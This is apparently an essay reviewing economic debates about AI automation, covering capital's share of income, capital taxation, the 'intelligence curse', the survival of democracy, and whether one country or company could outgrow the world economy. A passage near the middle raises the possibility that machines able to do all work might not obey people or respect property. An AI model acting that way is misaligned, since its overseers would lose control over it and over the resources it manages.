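The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100%. That would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital to grow for ever relative to labour. Capital can grow for ever only if new machines always earn enough to make saving worthwhile. If chips lose 30% of their value each year and savers want a 3% return for waiting, the machines have to earn 33% a year, however many already exist. If returns fell below that level, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

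Returns on machines might stay above that 33% threshold for a long time. Forethought estimates that once AI can do all human work, physical capital could double about every year, which implies returns far above that. Albrecht is right that this may not last forever, since land or energy could run short. But even if capital's share stopped at 80%, it would be at least twice its usual historical level, and owners would have much more money for politics than everyone else.

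Albrecht's second objection is that a tax on mobile capital would hurt workers. If savers insist on earning 5% after tax and the government takes half of all capital income, companies have to earn 10% before tax to attract investment. They build fewer machines until the remaining ones earn that much, and workers with fewer machines earn lower wages. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving to another country, but they could still save less and spend more.

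This is a serious problem for a tax introduced while most people still live on wages. Mowshowitz replies that it is beside the point once capital has replaced labour, because there would be hardly any wages left to reduce. In such a rich economy, a very small tax could support everyone. Trammell and Patel grant that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today, but think limiting inequality would justify it. In a note added in January 2026, they discuss a flat tax on consumption, which would not discourage saving. They conclude that it could pay for benefits but would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated.

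Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, expects people to go on working. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and 1% two centuries later, because people moved into jobs nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He thinks robots may do every existing job, but people will still want human artists, podcasters and lovers. He also thinks that if machines could make everything, everyone could have everything, and it would hardly matter who owned the robots.

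There is some evidence that people value human work for its own sake. The economist Alex Imas calls the jobs that depend on this preference the relational sector. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he described an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print if a person rather than AI had made it. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print but about the same for the AI one. The experiment did not test whether such purchases could support most of the population.

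Trammell answers in the same conversation that inventors keep creating new things to spend money on. A medieval Mongolian economist might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yurts and yogurt and would spend the rest of their income on singers. People became far richer, but they bought cars, medicines and computers, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects this pattern to continue, though not with much confidence. The day after Albrecht published, the authors added a note that people might still work under full automation, and might even earn very high wages. Their argument depends on owners no longer needing that work to produce things.

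Thompson and Mowshowitz share a more basic doubt about whether machines capable of doing everything would still obey people and respect human property. If they didn't, the distribution of shares would matter very little. Trammell and Patel mostly assume they would, which is reasonable in an essay about inequality, but their conclusions therefore depend on people keeping control of AI.

### Competition when nobody needs workers

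Competition between companies has helped workers mainly by raising wages, as employers bid against each other for staff, and by lowering prices, as sellers undercut each other. Under full automation the first benefit would largely disappear, because companies that don't need workers won't compete to hire them. Lower prices would still help people with money to spend. But Mowshowitz, replying to those who trust markets to spread the gains, points out that someone with no income and no capital can starve no matter how cheap food becomes.

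If the companies that buy AI kept the savings from lower prices, competition would mostly move profit from one group of owners to another. Suppose cheap open-weight models force AI developers to cut their prices by $100 billion a year, and the listed companies that buy AI keep all of it as profit. In 2023 the richest 1% of Americans owned 54% of the public shares held by American households, and the next 9% owned another 39%, according to figures Trammell and Patel give. If the profits followed those shares, $93 billion would go to the richest tenth of the population and $1 billion to the poorer half.

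People with modest savings could do better than this suggests. Trammell argues in the interview that full automation would bring high returns or rapidly falling prices, so a small sum could soon buy a lot. At a return of 100% a year, $1,000 would become about $1 million in ten years. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in housing, which Trammell and Patel expect to benefit much less from automation than company shares.

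Patel now hopes that AI models will become a commodity like electricity, with most of the gains going to users. Patel also says that a few leading laboratories are an obvious target for governments, as the threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic showed. Trammell replies that close competition makes it harder for a developer to slow down for safety, and that a company could be far ahead and still have millions of shareholders. Dispersed ownership would spread the profits more directly than competition does, but small shareholders would gain little control if the founders kept shares with extra votes.

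Competition might still protect the government. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that if several large AI companies, or many smaller users of open models, held each other in check, no group would be strong enough to overthrow the government. Voters could then tax the owners, and might do so more willingly once the rich no longer seemed necessary for growth. Competition helps in this way only if the government still answers to voters.

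### The intelligence curse

Governments might stop answering to voters once they no longer needed voters' work. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states look after people because people produce taxable income and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. Schools, roads and honest courts make people more productive, so a government that depends on taxing their income has a reason to provide them. If nearly all its revenue came from AI companies, it would gain more by spending on power stations and data centres.

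The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether other countries' dependence on corporate taxes approaches these levels.

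The evidence from oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, each country earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had kept the same autocrat since then. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt.

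Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, for example, had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Its government put the money into a fund now worth $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian.

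Drago and Laine expect the resource curse to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people in their ministries and armies, while AI could replace officials and soldiers as well as workers. Cheap drones and constant surveillance could make a revolt hopeless, which would remove the pressure that Eibl and Hertog think produced Oman's welfare state.

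Oil also differs from AI because it stays in the ground, so a government can raise taxes on it or take over the oil company, while an AI company can build its next data centre elsewhere. A government that relied on taxes from AI would therefore depend less on its citizens and more on the owners of AI companies, which would weaken voters and increase the owners' structural power. If governments competed for AI investment by cutting the taxes that paid for welfare, the two checks would together work against the public.

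### Could democracy outlast the need for workers?

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive. One theory holds that it spread because industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise, so it might disappear when workers lose that power. Trammell and Patel reply that the ability to destroy things can also give people power. AI may make it easier for many people to do great damage, for example with engineered viruses. The essay doesn't recommend blackmail, but argues that with some imagination, societies could find ways to keep power widely shared. The authors think people could preserve democracy deliberately, just as people who wanted to stay fit had to start exercising deliberately when machines took over physical work.

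The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected in a comment on their essay that engineered viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If large populations did become that dangerous, rulers would have a motive to control them more tightly or reduce their numbers. Kulveit is convincing on this point. A person who could start an epidemic might frighten a government, but would not gain a say in policies such as tax law.

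The oil evidence supports Trammell and Patel better than their argument about destruction does. Norway and the countries in Masi and Ricciuti's study suggest that institutions built before a windfall can survive it. But all of those countries still needed human voters, judges and soldiers. Trammell suggested in Patel's interview that the custom of entrusting such political roles only to people is probably temporary, since a more efficient system run by AI would tend to outcompete the alternatives. If so, a democracy might keep its elections while its elected officials controlled less and less.

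Voters could use their power, while they still have it, to become owners of capital. Imas worries that people living on a government cheque would be vulnerable to whoever held office, and thinks they would be safer owning shares. Trammell and Patel also want governments to redistribute capital itself, and think large inheritances are a particularly good thing to tax. Shares would not be perfectly safe either, as the Yukos case shows, though a government would probably find it harder to confiscate property from millions of voters than from one unpopular billionaire.

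### Could one country or company outgrow the rest?

Economies have usually grown at a roughly steady percentage rate, so a country eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. Forethought argues that this could change once output can buy more AI and robots, which produce more output in turn. Larger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy that starts with output Y₀ has, after t years,

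Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t),

where k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. Suppose k is 0.05, and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. After five years their outputs are 4 and 1.3, and after nine years they are 20 and 1.8. The larger country's share of the total has risen from 67% to 92%. The formula gives it infinite output after ten years, so it can describe only a limited period, but it shows how a moderate lead could become overwhelming.

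Trade makes this much less likely. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if other countries traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be three times as large and would grow faster. Forethought concludes that a country or alliance would need more than half of world output to outgrow the others. It thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

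The leader would also struggle to make everything itself. No country can produce advanced chips alone without a large initial loss of output, though a leader might accept such a loss if its economy doubled every year. Forethought thinks followers' ability to copy the leader is a bigger obstacle. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. AI would show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for the business, the German companies might keep most of the gains. So competition between AI developers could keep a country from dominating the world economy, even if that competition did little for people without capital.

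One reader replied to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that followers would find it harder to copy the leader once AI did all the research, because there would be no employees to leak secrets or human spies in the labs. Even a small country with a long enough lead could then outgrow the others, unless they attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. Full automation might protect a leader's research, but foreign customers could still take apart the robots it sold them or train their own models on its AI's answers.

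A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought supposes that a company with a monopoly on frontier AI has $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's robots and factories doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If they doubled once a year, which is nearer Forethought's estimate for the period just after AI matches human abilities, it would have only $1.7 trillion. Reaching $400 trillion would then take almost nine years, even if no one else's capital grew, and leading developers today are only months ahead of their competitors. Forethought says in a later note that the faster doubling would be more plausible if software improved in a rapid burst before the company started building factories.

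The company would also need its government to let this happen. Its factories could make weapons, so officials would have a strong reason to stop it. Forethought expects such a company to lobby fiercely and to make the government depend on its services as early as possible.
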